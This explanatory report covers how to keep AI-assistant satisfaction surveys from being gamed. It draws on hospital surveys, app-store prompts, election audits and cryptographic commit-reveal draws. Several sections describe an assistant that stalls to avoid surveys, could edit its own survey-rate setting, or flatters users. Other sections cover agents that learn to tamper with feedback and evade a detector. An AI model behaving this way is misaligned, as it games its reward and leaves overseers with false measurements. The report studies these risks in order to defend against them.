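Suppose a task has failed. If the assistant admits this and closes the task, a survey follows 10% of the time, and the average answer is −0.4. If it stalls by asking more questions, users become angrier and would answer −0.8 on average, but a survey follows only 1% of the time. The average reward is therefore −0.04 for admitting the failure (10% of −0.4) and −0.008 for stalling, so training favours stalling. If a separate scheduler surveys 5% of users whatever the assistant does, the average reward is −0.02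 for admitting the failure and −0.04 for stalling, so training favours admitting it.

### A hospital survey run by outsiders

US hospitals face a similar temptation. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs public health insurance for older people, publishes patients' ratings of general hospitals and uses them in adjusting what it pays each hospital. The ratings come from a survey called HCAHPS. The scores published in April 2025 were based on about 2.21 million completed surveys from 4,381 hospitals.

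According to training slides from HCAHPS (2025), the hospital supplies a list of discharged patients, and a CMS-approved vendor removes ineligible patients to form the sampling frame, draws a random sample and sends out the survey. CMS oversees the vendors, adjusts the results and publishes them. A hospital can get approval to run the survey itself, but vendors handled 99.98% of surveys in the second quarter of 2024.

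Several of the rules prevent a hospital from picking a favourable time to ask. The sample must include discharges from every month of the year, and every eligible discharge must have a chance of selection. The hospital must use the same type of sampling throughout a quarter and needs CMS's permission to sample some groups of patients at a higher rate than others.

Each hospital needs at least 300 completed surveys a year, and vendors aim for 335 to be safe. In the slides' example, 17% of discharged patients are ineligible and 26% of the rest respond, so 0.83 × 0.26 = 21.6% of discharges yield a completed survey. The vendor therefore samples 335 / 0.216 = 1,551 discharges a year, or about 129 a month. It must keep sampling after it reaches 300, so a hospital can't end the survey while its score is high.

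The vendor first contacts patients between 48 hours and 42 days after discharge. By then the hospital has finished caring for them, so staff cannot give selected patients special treatment. Collection ends 49 days after the first attempt. In the second quarter of 2024, about 85% of hospitals used mail, 13% used the phone, and the rest used mail followed by phone calls. For patients discharged since January 2025, the rules also allow three sequences that begin with emails and continue by mail, phone or both. Emails can reach only patients whose email address the hospital has recorded, but the later letter or call may reach the others.

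Hospitals may tell patients that a survey might come and encourage them to answer it. Hospitals may not show patients the questionnaire before discharge, offer them any incentive, or say anything meant to influence the results. Staff should not be able to find out whether a patient they cared for responded.

The weak point is the discharge list, which the hospital supplies. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 eligible patients, of whom 700 are satisfied, and it omits 50 of the 300 who are not. The score rises from 70% to 700/950, or 74%, even if the vendor follows every rule. A hospital could also send the list late, so that patients answer when their memories have faded.

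HCAHPS strongly recommends recording how many patients are excluded in each category, such as those who went to a nursing home or into hospice care, and vendors must keep the sampling frame for three years. These records would show a sudden rise in exclusions, but not a patient who was never on the list. Billing records could provide a check for missing patients, since a hospital has to report a stay to get paid for it. An AI company can similarly take its sampling frame from login or billing records instead of the assistant's reports of which tasks it finished.

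### Surveys in a coding assistant

Claude Code separates the roles less completely. Its survey rate is a number in a settings file, and Claude Code can read and edit files. Anthropic's settings guide describes several tiers, from a user's own file up to a "managed" tier, which an organisation's IT staff deploy and no other tier can override. Claude Code applies most changes to these files without a restart.

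Claude could in principle set the survey rate to zero during a session that was going badly, if its permissions let it edit one of the lower tiers. If the rate were 0 or 1, Claude could also tell whether to expect a survey just by reading the file. An organisation can prevent the edit by fixing the rate in the managed tier.

Claude has a tool for ending conversations with abusive users. Anthropic says users normally can't remove it because such a safeguard "holds only if the session it applies to can't turn it off". Similarly, the assistant shouldn't be able to turn off a survey, though users should still be free to do so.

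Anthropic reports no case of Claude tampering with its survey rate. Claude has little to gain from doing so, because Anthropic trains on neither the ratings nor the transcripts that users can choose to share after rating. An organisation that blocks non-essential traffic can also turn the survey back on and log the ratings only to its own system.

When one of Anthropic's corporate customers surveys its own staff, the customer's administrators choose the dates, the audience, the questions and the product in which the survey appears. Anthropic sends them the answers instead of keeping them. But administrators can watch the results arrive and close the survey early, so they could stop when the results look good. This hardly matters for the default questions, most of which ask for written accounts of how people use Claude, but it would matter for a question about satisfaction. Exported answers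 also include each person's email address, which may make staff less frank than hospital patients.

Another Claude Code feature lets the model start a request for feedback. Claude can draft a report to Anthropic when it cannot help, when it or the user notices a mistake, when a tool keeps failing, or when the user asks for one. According to Anthropic's tools reference, the draft stays on the user's machine until the user sends it, and the user can edit or discard it or turn the feature off. By default, a session shows at most three cards announcing a draft.

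These limits protect the user's privacy and attention, but they would not make the number of reports a fair measure of quality. Claude decides which failures to write up, so a version that overlooked more of its own mistakes would produce fewer reports and appear better. Anthropic does not describe using the drafts as a score. The drafts can still be useful as bug reports, since a bug is worth fixing even if the reports are not representative of all failures.

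### Prompts that the app store controls

Apple and Google take part of the scheduling away from app developers. MacRumors' *iOS 11 Requires Developers to Use Apple's New In-App Ratings API* (2017) reports that Apple told developers to use its own rating prompt and said it would disallow custom ones. An app can now only request the prompt, and Apple's policy determines whether it appears, up to a maximum of three times a year for each user.

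Google also has quotas, and it tells developers not to ask users anything before or during the prompt, including "Do you like the app?" This rule stops developers from using a question to screen out unhappy users, but they can still guess who is happy from users' behaviour.

Both companies let the developer choose when to make the request. Limiting how often developers can ask may even make timing manipulation more tempting, because a developer with only three chances a year has more reason to save them for when users are happiest. To remove the bias, the store would have to choose the moment as well. It could pick a random day for each user and show the prompt the next time that person opened the app.

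An outside scheduler can also go wrong without the developer noticing. In *requestReview() prompting repeatedly*, a post on Apple's developer site, a developer reports that one user saw the prompt roughly every day, even after leaving a rating. A single complaint does not establish a fault, but this developer learned of the problem only from user reports.

### Why an agent might avoid asking

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. The goal is a reward function, a rule that scores everything the agent does, and the agent learns which reward function is correct by asking people.

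A process by which an agent learns its reward function is *unriggable* if, at every point, the average of the reward functions the agent might end up with is the same whatever it does next. Otherwise the process is *riggable*, and the agent can steer its own goal. The process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the world, so that the agent's questions can reveal the goal but not change it.

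Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer. Banking is the easier goal and earns a reward of 10, while medicine earns 1. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask, so the learning is riggable. If the parents always agree, the learning is uninfluenceable. If each parent is equally likely to say either, regardless of what the other says, banking is equally likely whichever parent the child asks. The learning is then unriggable, although the choice of parent can still change the result.

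Armstrong and colleagues prove that uninfluenceable learning is always unriggable. They also prove a partial converse, that any unriggable process has the same average reward functions as some uninfluenceable one if the set of possible worlds is large enough. Another theorem shows that the reward functions of any riggable process can be reassigned so that the agent's best plan is certain to do worse than some alternative by every one of them. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point whether the goal is to be a banker or a doctor. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1, even though asking the father would be better under either goal.

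One of their simulations closely resembles an assistant that avoids surveys. An agent on a small grid could collect money (the banker's goal) or a stethoscope (the doctor's), and could first ask a parent which goal to pursue. The agent had learned that both parents would say doctor, but it treated the two goals as equally likely until it asked. It therefore valued going straight for the money at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, where 0.1 is the deduction for the move. Asking would have fixed its goal as medicine, worth at most 1, so it learned not to ask. Under the correct goal it scored −0.1, when it could have scored 0.9 by going straight for the stethoscope.

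Armstrong and colleagues assume an agent that knows how its actions affect what it will learn and plans accordingly. A trained assistant may only approximate this, by picking up habits that happen to be rewarded. A satisfaction rating depends on both the user's standards and how well the assistant met them. A good assistant should affect how well it meets those standards, but not the standards themselves or whether the user is surveyed. An outside scheduler removes the assistant's choice of whether to ask, but doesn't stop it from making users easier to please, so the learning can still be riggable.

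The proposed solution defines the goal as whatever the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy. In the simulation, the default was to ask the mother, so her answer set the goal whatever the agent did. The nearest equivalent for a survey is a schedule that stays the same however the assistant behaves.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so a great deal has to be settled in advance. This seems to conflict with *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), which recommends continually updating an agent's reward function to reduce the harm from a badly chosen one. In a survey programme, the two recommendations are partly compatible, because the company can keep learning from new answers without changing the rule for when to ask.

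### Rating a reply the assistant did not give

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, begin with a personal assistant that regularly asks how satisfied its user is, and that may learn to make the user easier to satisfy. Their solution separates what the agent does from what the user rates:

1. The agent draws two possible actions independently from the same policy.
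2. It carries out one of them and asks the user to rate the other.
3. Training makes the rated action more or less likely, depending on the rating.

Suppose half of an assistant's replies are helpful and half are flattering. A helpful reply deserves a rating of 1 and a flattering one 0, but flattery adds 5 to whatever rating the user gives next. If users rate the reply they just received, helpful replies get 1 and flattering ones get 5, so training favours flattery. If they instead rate a separately drawn reply, half the ratings of each kind of reply follow flattery, which adds 2.5 on average to both. Helpful replies then average 3.5 and flattering ones 2.5, which restores the correct difference of 1.

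The proof for one common training method is short. Write k for the rated action, δ(k) for its deserved rating, c for the amount that tampering adds, and g(k) for the direction in which training moves the model to make k more likely. Because the agent draws k separately from the action it takes, c and g(k) are independent, and the average update is

E[(δ(k) + c) g(k)] = E[δ(k) g(k)] + E[c] × E[g(k)].

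The average of g(k) is always zero, because the actions cannot all become more likely at once. The last term therefore disappears, and the average update is the same as without tampering. For a second training method, Uesato and colleagues prove that the learned differences between actions converge to the differences in deserved ratings.

The argument extends to timing, although Uesato and colleagues do not discuss surveys that appear only sometimes. If the assistant's action changes the chance of a survey, it changes that chance equally for every reply the survey might be about. The assistant therefore gains no advantage by stalling, but the company still learns less about the situations in which it stalls. A satisfaction score calculated from those surveys would still be biased.

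Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D room where an agent collects apples. The program stored each item of feedback as the distance between two blocks, so the agent could change the feedback by pushing or throwing the blocks.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary RL with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
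| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from having each action rated on its overall merits, which removes the incentive to set up tampering for later. Rating a separately drawn action then cut tampering from 18% to 6%, the same rate as an agent with secure feedback. The results are averages of only two training runs, and the ratings came from a trained network instead of people.

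The detector caught every episode of tampering by an agent that had trained without it. But an agent that trained against it learned to shift the blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. A company that penalised its assistant for detected survey avoidance might likewise teach it to avoid surveys less visibly, so taking away the assistant's control over the schedule is safer.

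An ordinary satisfaction survey asks about the session the user just had, so it is fully exposed to this kind of tampering. A decoupled survey could occasionally show the user a second reply, drawn separately from the same model, and ask how good it would have been. This is practical for a short answer but much harder for a programming task, because the user would have to judge the work without seeing its results.

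The proof also assumes that tampering raises every rating by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails if flattery makes users like flattery more, because their ratings of other flattering replies would then rise the most.

### What if the company wants a high score too?

Keeping the assistant away from the schedule does not help much if the people who run the scheduler also gain from a high score. A product team with a satisfaction target could loosen the trigger rule more easily than an assistant could.

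The risk of timing manipulation depends on how the company uses the score. If the company uses it only to decide what to fix, an inflated score leads to worse decisions, so senior managers have a reason to want an accurate one. The team being scored may not, so the scheduler should be controlled by people whose pay and targets don't depend on the score. If the company publishes the score or uses it to sell the product, moving the scheduler to another team is not enough, because the whole company benefits from a high score.

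Hiring an outside vendor only partly solves the problem. Hospitals contract with their own HCAHPS vendors, and a vendor whose clients score badly may fear losing them. CMS limits this conflict by writing the sampling rules, approving and inspecting the vendors, and calculating the published scores itself. CMS pays for much of the care, so it has no obvious reason to inflate a hospital's scores. App stores are a less reassuring model. Apple sets the rules for rating prompts and also has its own apps in the store, including Podcasts, whose rating rose sharply after it began prompting users.

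Normally, no regulator oversees an AI company's satisfaction survey. Large customers may be the best substitute, because they pay for the product and want to know whether it helps their staff. They can already collect the ratings themselves with Claude Code, but the manager who chose the product may hope for a good score.

If the company runs the scheduler itself, outsiders need a way to verify that it followed the stated rule. Otherwise the company can change how the scheduler works without anyone noticing. Anthropic, for instance, can adjust its limit on feedback cards from its own servers without releasing a new version of Claude Code.

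## How can a trigger rule be fixed in advance and checked?

Outsiders can check that a company followed its survey rule only if the company publishes the whole rule before the survey begins and keeps records that show who should have received a survey. A company can pass such an audit and still report a score that is too high if, for example, its rule excludes every session that ended in a crash.

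### What the rule must contain

A complete rule defines the eligible interactions, the survey rate, any strata, the cool-off period and the exact wording of the question. It also sets out how the company will treat missing answers and calculate the score, when the survey will end, and how the company may change the rule. If the rule leaves any of these out, someone can decide it after seeing the answers. Suppose 1,000 users get a survey, 240 answer "satisfied", 160 answer "dissatisfied" and 600 don't answer. The score is 60% if the company ignores the 600 and 24% if it counts them as not satisfied. A company could defend either figure, so it should choose the method before it knows the results.

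Two companies publish enough detail to compare with this list. Kapa sells AI assistants that answer questions on other companies' websites. According to its *User satisfaction*, each question has a 4% chance of leading to a survey. Moveworks makes an AI assistant for company staff, and its *Customer Satisfaction Survey (CSAT)* describes a weekly message to a random 20% of recent users.

| | Kapa | Moveworks |
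|---|---|---|
| Eligible interactions | Questions asked through the website widget | Users active in the last 8 days |
| Rate | 4% per question | 20% of eligible users, every Wednesday |
| Strata | Not stated | Not stated |
| Cool-off period | 30 days | 180 days |
| Question | Answer quality, from 1 to 5; no exact wording | Overall satisfaction, from 1 to 5 stars; no exact wording |
| Missing answers | Not stated | Not stated, but the rating buttons expire after 30 days |
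| Analysis | Score appears after 10 ratings | A user's last rating counts |
| End date | None | None |
| Procedure for changes | Not stated | Not stated |

Both are help pages for customers, and neither company presents its page as a commitment, but the gaps would matter in an audit. Kapa does not define what counts as a question. If every rephrasing counts as a new one, a user who has to ask four times has a 15% chance of a survey, compared with 4% for a user who gets a good answer at once. Moveworks sends its batches seven days apart, but each batch covers the previous eight days. Someone who uses the assistant only on a Tuesday afternoon therefore falls into two batches and has a 36% chance of a survey, compared with 20% for someone who uses it only on a Friday.

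Moveworks' rule also seems to have changed. Its *CSAT in Copilot* page, apparently an older one, gives the same 8-day and 180-day limits but no 20% draw, so every eligible user would get a survey. Moveworks may have had a good reason to add the draw, since without it someone who uses the assistant every week would get a survey exactly 26 weeks after the last one, which is easy to predict. But neither page mentions a change, and a change like this can affect the score.

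Suppose 1,000 people use an assistant every week, and 80% of them are satisfied. Another 1,000 use it in only one week out of 26, and 50% of them are satisfied. Without the draw, everyone gets a survey once every 26 weeks, and the score is 65% if they all answer. With the draw, weekly users get a survey about every 30 weeks, but each occasional user has a one in five chance of getting one in any 26 weeks. The score rises to 74% with no change in anyone's opinion.

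### Ending the survey on a good week

Even when every draw is fair, a team can bias a score by choosing when to stop the survey. Suppose 60% of users are satisfied and a survey brings in 100 answers a week. The team plans to run it for two weeks but looks at the score after the first. If the score is above 60%, the team stops and reports that score. Otherwise, it runs the second week and reports the average of both.

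In the surveys that end early, the reported score averages about 64%. In the others it averages about 58%, because the second week dilutes the bad luck of the first. Each case happens about half the time, so the overall average is about 61%. The extra point arises because surveys with a lucky first week end before a second week can dilute that luck.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, prove a general formula for this error. If N is the number of answers when the survey stops, then

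average reported mean − true mean = −Cov(reported mean, N) / E[N].

When good scores end the survey sooner, the covariance is negative, so the score is too high on average. In one of their examples, someone keeps sampling until the first success. If a team stopped its survey at the first satisfied answer, and the true figure was 60%, the score would average 77%. Setting a deadline reduces the error but does not remove it. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) shows that the average is still too high when a test stops at a good result or a fixed limit, whichever comes first.

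Choosing which period to report has the same effect. If a survey collects 100 answers a month and true satisfaction stays at 60% all year, the best of the twelve monthly scores will be about 68% on average. The dashboard in Moveworks' *CSAT Analytics* lets customers change the date range, which is useful but also makes it easy to pick a good month. The rule should therefore fix the reporting period as well as the end date. *All-Customer CSAT Survey (CS)*, from the software company GitLab, lists a send date and a close date. One of GitLab's 2025 surveys ran from 27 May to 20 June.

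The same problem affects A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on randomly assigned users. A standard test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate keeps to that rate only if the team checks the results once, at a sample size set in advance. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) notes that the rate generally exceeds 5% if the team keeps checking and stops at the first significant result, and approaches 100% if the test can go on indefinitely. A team could therefore conclude that an update had raised satisfaction when the update had no effect.

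Sometimes a company needs to check survey results early, for instance to catch an update that is making users miserable. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) offers p-values that stay valid whenever someone decides to stop collecting data. These control the false-alarm rate but don't correct the average, so a satisfaction score from a survey that ended early still needs some caution.

### Commit and reveal

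Publishing the rule does not prove that the scheduler made fair draws. A company can prove this without letting the assistant predict the surveys, by using hash functions, the same kind of calculation that LinkedIn uses to put members into buckets. For a well-designed cryptographic hash function, nobody can feasibly work back from the result to the input or find a second input with the same result. The scheme works as follows:

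1. Before the survey period, the company generates a long random key and keeps it secret. It publishes the full rule and the hash of the key.
2. The login system gives each eligible unit, such as one user on one day, an identifier.
3. The scheduler puts the key and the identifier through a keyed hash, which gives a number that looks random to anyone without the key. If the numbers run from 0 to 9,999 and the survey rate is 5%, a survey is due when the number is below 500.
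4. The recorder logs every identifier, including those without a survey, and publishes a hash of each day's log so that nobody can edit it unnoticed.
5. When the period ends, the company reveals the key. Auditors check that its hash matches the one from step 1, recalculate the number for every identifier and compare the results with the log.

If an identifier gives 312 and the log shows no survey, the auditors have found a missing survey without needing statistics. If the company switched keys halfway through, the new key would not match the published hash. The key must be long because an assistant could find a four-digit one by hashing all 10,000 possibilities and comparing the results with the published hash.

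The identifiers must exist before the assistant can influence them. If the identifier were a hash of the conversation's text, an assistant that had obtained the key could reword its last reply until the number reached 500 or more, and each attempt would have a 95% chance of working. Staff who knew the key could similarly give an unhappy user's session a new identifier. An assistant without the key couldn't avoid a particular draw, but if each task had its own identifier, it could add draws by splitting the tasks that went well. An identifier made from an account number and a date avoids all these problems. The date is necessary because the account number alone would select the same users every day.

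Engineers who measure internet traffic have faced similar manipulation. They estimate how well a network performs by sampling packets, the small units in which data travels. *Software-Defined Adversarial Trajectory Sampling* (2017) points out that a router that knows which packets will be sampled can drop all the others without anyone noticing. When samplers in different places must all pick the same packets, *Security Vulnerabilities and Solutions* recommends using a function with a secret key and changing the key each time information about the sampling leaks. In *Verifiable Network-Performance Measurements* (2010), the sampler instead keeps a record of recent packets until a special "marker" packet arrives. The marker determines which of those earlier packets enter the sample, when it is too late for a router to give them better treatment.

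### Dice and public beacons

The company can still manipulate a commit-and-reveal draw because it chooses the key. It could try 1,000 keys on its list of users and commit to the one that selects the group with the highest past ratings. If past ratings predicted new ones perfectly, the best of 1,000 random samples of 400 answers would score about 8 points too high. The auditors would find nothing wrong, because every draw would match the key.

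Election audits in the US prevent this by fixing the list of ballots before anyone knows the random numbers. In Colorado, officials check the count by examining randomly chosen paper ballots. Under the Colorado Secretary of State's *Election Rules* (2024), counties upload a list of their ballots, called a manifest, and its hash by the tenth day after the election. On the thirteenth day, members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die to produce a seed of at least 20 digits, which determines the sample. In Pennsylvania in 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Auditing Election Results*, counties also prepared their manifests before state officials rolled dice on a livestream on 13 November. Anyone with the manifest and the seed can repeat the selection, and the Orange County Registrar of Voters' *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* directs observers to a free online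 tool for doing so.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, uses a similar procedure to choose volunteers for the committee that nominates its leaders. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004) describes how the organisers publish the exact algorithm and name future sources of randomness, such as government lotteries, before the results exist. They also publish the list of eligible volunteers early enough to settle disputes about who belongs on it. A survey team could publish its sampling frame early for the same reason.

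Election officials can publish the seed at once because the ballots are already in storage and publication cannot change them. An assistant, however, could use a public seed to work out which future sessions will get surveys. A company can prevent this by committing to a secret key, then having someone roll the dice in public, and generating the schedule from both. The company has to choose the key before it knows the roll, so it cannot pick one that gives a favourable schedule, and the assistant cannot predict the surveys without the key.

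The alternative is to base the draw on public random numbers that appear after the sessions end. A randomness beacon publishes such numbers on a timetable. *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a beacon that can produce a fresh, time-stamped and signed number every minute. A company could publish a hash of the day's user list just before midnight, use the first number after midnight to select users, and send the surveys in the morning. The company would need no secret key, because the number would not exist while the assistant was working.

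Dice are easier for the public to understand and watch, but people have to meet to roll them. A beacon suits daily surveys better, although outsiders have to trust its operator. To reduce this reliance, NIST has each beacon commit in advance to the randomness in its next number, which lets users safely combine several beacons.

Recalculating the draws would not show whether the key had leaked. As *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* points out, auditors can check every step of a computer's random number algorithm, but anyone who knew the seed could have predicted the output.

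A company might also refuse to reveal its key if it expected the audit to go badly. Choi describes Bicorn, a protocol that can recover a withheld value using a timed commitment. A survey may only need a rule that counts a missing key as a failed audit, or an outsider who holds a copy of the key from the start.

### An audit of the survey rates

Auditors should also compare survey rates across different groups of sessions, whether or not they have the key. Suppose the rule gives each of 20,000 sessions an independent 5% chance of a survey. The expected number of surveys is 1,000, with a standard deviation of √(20,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 31. Suppose exactly 1,000 appeared. An independent classifier marks 4,000 of the sessions as frustrating for the user, and only 140 of those had a survey, compared with the 200 expected under the rule.

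| Sessions | Expected surveys | Actual surveys | Standard deviation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 frustrating | 200 | 140 | 14 | 4.4 standard deviations low |
| 16,000 others | 800 | 860 | 28 | 2.2 standard deviations high |
| All 20,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 31 | None |

A shortfall this large among the frustrating sessions would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 audits. If 30% of users in frustrating sessions and 70% in the others are satisfied, the true satisfaction rate is 62%, but the surveys average 64.4%. Nobody could have found this 2.4-point error from the score alone, because the score's margin of error is about 3 points, but it is clear from comparing how often each kind of session was surveyed.

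The test does not identify the cause. Frustrated users may have closed the window before the question could load, or more of them may have been in a cool-off period, in which case the auditors should not have counted those sessions as eligible. Auditors can narrow down the cause by using the key to recalculate how many surveys were due. If about 200 were due and 140 appeared, something blocked about 60 of them. If only 140 were due, the scheduler followed the key, but someone who knew the key may have tampered with the identifiers. Recalculating the draws alone would not have revealed that problem.

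Auditors who compare many groups should expect some false alarms, about one for every 20 groups at the usual 5% threshold. Flagging only differences of at least three standard deviations reduces the chance of any false alarm across 20 groups to about 5%, but the test then misses large differences in small groups. In a group of 400 sessions with 20 expected surveys, for example, it would not flag a fall to 8. The calculation assumes a separate draw for each session. If the scheduler draws users instead, the auditors should count users rather than sessions.

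This audit needs records of what was not measured, as does the test for air monitors that shut down before days with bad air. According to *Now in Data API* (vpawar, 2025), Moveworks' customers can now retrieve users' written comments automatically, but an auditor would also need a list of the eligible users who got no message.

### Changing a bad rule

A company sometimes has good reason to change its rule during a survey. Users may misunderstand the question, as many did with Apple's Podcasts prompt, or a fault may show the survey to the same person every day. But if the company can change the rule whenever it likes, committing to it in advance does little to prevent timing manipulation.

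Colorado's election rules offer a reasonable compromise. Colorado Secretary of State's *County Security Procedures* requires county clerks to submit a security plan at least 60 days before an election. Clerks can amend the plan later if unforeseen circumstances require it, but they must document the change and file it within five days. Colorado Secretary of State's *Post-election audit* is looser in one respect, because it lets the Secretary alter any of the main requirements by order. Its public history lists 15 dates between 2014 and 2023 on which new versions took effect, so outsiders can tell which version applied to a given election. The history covers formal amendments but does not list these orders.

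For a survey, the log should give the old and new wording, the date, the reason, and whether the people who approved the change had already seen the scores. Ordinary changes can wait until the next survey period and start with a new key. A harmful survey should stop immediately, but a company could also use an emergency stop to end the survey in a week when scores are good. The rule should therefore list the permitted reasons in advance, such as a survey window that blocks people's work, and require the company to publish the answers collected so far.

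GitLab's *Product Customer Satisfaction (CSAT) Survey* is a good example of a public record. It explains when and why GitLab switched from asking users how likely they were to recommend the product to asking how satisfied they were. Readers of such a record can tell that they should not compare the two scores, but not how much of a later rise or fall comes from the new question.

To measure that, a company can apply the old rule to a randomly chosen half of its users and the new rule to the other half. In the earlier example, adding a 20% draw raised the score from 65% to 74%. With 1,000 answers under each rule, the margin of error for the difference is about 4 points, so a 9-point gap would be clear. The company could then subtract the gap when it compares new scores with old ones. This also gives the company much less reason to choose an amendment because it raises the score, since everyone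 can see how much of the improvement came from the rule.

Running the old and new rules side by side takes time, however. With a 180-day cool-off period, the mix of heavy and light users takes at least half a year to settle under the new rule, and in the meantime each rule gets only half the answers. If the old survey is harmful, the company can't keep running it for comparison and should start a new series instead of joining the two sets of scores on one chart.

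## What do holdout users reveal?

An audit can show that a company surveyed its users as promised, but not whether a rising score means they are better off. To find that out, the company needs to compare them with randomly chosen holdout users. The comparison can answer different questions depending on what the company withholds from the holdout users.

| What the holdout users miss | Comparison group | Question |
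|---|---|---|
| Surveys | Users who may get surveys | Does surveying people change what they do? |
| Having their answers used in training and tuning | Users whose answers the company does use | Has the company over-optimised the score? |
| An update | Users who get the update | Does the update leave people better off? |

A company has over-optimised a score when its efforts to raise the score have lifted it further than any real improvement would.

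### Users who never get a survey

People who never get a survey have no satisfaction score, so the company has to compare them with surveyed users on something it records for everyone, such as how often they come back. LinkedIn's rotating buckets allow this comparison because each week the app can show the survey to one bucket of members and not to the others. Duan and colleagues report, without giving figures, that the survey caused consistent short-term drops in business metrics, which disappeared in the medium and long term as long as members had an adequate cool-off period. The survey could have caused these drops without annoying anyone, because it took up space where a member might have clicked on an article or an advertisement and pushed everything else down the page.

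LinkedIn rotates survey eligibility among buckets of members, so a member who sees no survey this week will be eligible for one later. The comparison therefore measures the effect of one survey. To measure the effect of years of surveys, a company would need a group that it never surveys.

Answering a survey may also change what people buy. Rice Business' *Customer Satisfaction Surveys Can Change What You Buy Next* describes a study by Utpal Dholakia, Robert Westbrook and Siddharth Singh of a large car repair company. They compared 5,225 customers who had completed a satisfaction survey with 6,148 whom the company had never invited to take one. The survey takers were less likely to buy the same service again in the short run, but more likely to do so in the following months.

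This comparison is weak because the first group chose to answer. Suppose 10% of customers would answer a survey, and 70% of them return within a year whether or not they get one, while 50% of other customers return. Among customers with no invitation, 52% will return. The people who answered then look 18 percentage points more loyal, although the survey had no effect. Loyalty alone would not explain why they bought less at first, but other differences might. Someone who has just paid for a big repair may be more eager to give an opinion and less likely to need another repair soon.

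It is safer to compare everyone the company invited, whether or not they answered, with everyone it randomly left out. However, this dilutes the effect. If answering raises the chance of returning by 5 percentage points, and 10% of those invited answer, the two groups will differ by only half a point. To reduce the margin of error to half a point, the company would need about 77,000 customers in each group.

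A never-surveyed group can also expose an assistant that takes less care when it expects no survey. If the assistant can tell who is in the group, those users may have to repeat their requests more often than surveyed users. Surveys could produce a similar gap by changing how people use the product, so the company should first compare the groups after assigning them but before sending any surveys. A gap at that stage would suggest that the assistant was treating the groups differently.

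### Keeping some answers out of training

Suppose a team tries ten versions of an assistant, collects 1,000 answers about each and releases the one with the highest score. If every version really satisfies 60% of users, the winner will score about 62.4% on average, because the team has picked the luckiest sample. New answers from users who had no part in the choice would average 60%. The difference between the two scores estimates how much the selection inflated the first.

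Such a comparison needs a lot of answers. If a share q of users is satisfied in both groups, and the groups supply n₁ and n₂ answers, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

√(q(1 − q) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

With q = 0.6 and 1,000 answers in each group, the standard error is √(0.24 × 0.002), or about 2.2 points. The 95% margin of error is about 4.3 points, so a team that had inflated its score by 2 points would usually go undetected.

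| Answers in each group | Standard error of the difference | Chance of detecting a 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 15% |
| 5,000 | 1.0 point | 53% |
| 20,000 | 0.5 points | 98% |

Extra answers from the larger group help only a little. With 1,000 held-out answers and 19,000 others, the standard error is still 1.6 points.

Even a very large holdout of this kind can miss the most worrying form of over-optimisation. If training on survey answers teaches an assistant to flatter everyone, the held-out users are flattered too, so their score also rises. The comparison can detect a version that was chosen because it scored well by chance, or a system that has adapted to particular users, but not behaviour that raises everyone's scores. To detect that, the company needs to compare the assistant with a second model that was never trained on the survey answers, and judge both by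 something other than satisfaction. Meta had such a comparison when it trained a chatbot to earn love reactions, because some users got a version that gave the reactions no weight.

A second model does not prevent the groups from influencing each other. One programmer may copy a colleague's prompt, and a video that becomes popular with one group may be recommended to the other. Duan and colleagues' conditions for a valid comparison include the stable unit treatment value assumption, which means that one person's result does not depend on which group anyone else is in.

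Assigning whole teams or companies to a group reduces the problem, but people who work together tend to give similar answers, so each answer provides less information. If each team supplies m answers and the correlation between teammates' answers is r, the survey needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many answers to be as precise as one that assigns people individually. With 20 answers per team and a correlation of 0.05, that is nearly twice as many.

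### Users who keep the older version

LinkedIn replaced its main mobile app in November 2015. Duan and colleagues would have liked to compare the old and new apps by assigning members to them at random, but the app stores controlled the release. A year later, about 5% of users still had the old app, but they could not serve as a holdout group because they differed considerably from other users in how they used LinkedIn and how they rated it.

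LinkedIn instead surveyed users of the old app before the launch and users of the new one afterwards, and weighted the answers to make the two groups comparable. Anything else that changed in the meantime could still have affected the result. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much bias remained, and that randomly assigning the app version would have made the comparison easier. Random assignment is often simpler for an AI assistant, since the model usually runs on the company's servers and the company can decide which users get which version.

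Random assignment does not guarantee that the people who answer in each group are comparable. Duan and colleagues warn that users who dislike a change are more likely to respond to a survey about the new version than to one about the old. Suppose both versions satisfy 60% of users. All users of the old version are equally likely to answer, but dissatisfied users of the new one are 1.5 times as likely to answer as satisfied ones. The old version will then score 60% and the new one 50%.

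The new version could also score too high if it had learned to time its surveys for good moments. The company should also compare measures it can record for every user, such as how often people repeat a request, abandon a task or cancel their subscription. If satisfaction rises but none of these improves, the rise may come from flattery or from differences in who answered the survey.

### Why surveys of active users look too good

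A score can also rise because dissatisfied users leave and a survey inside the product no longer reaches them, an effect called *departure bias*. Xiu, Cheng and colleagues at Apple (2023) give a formula for it in *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*.

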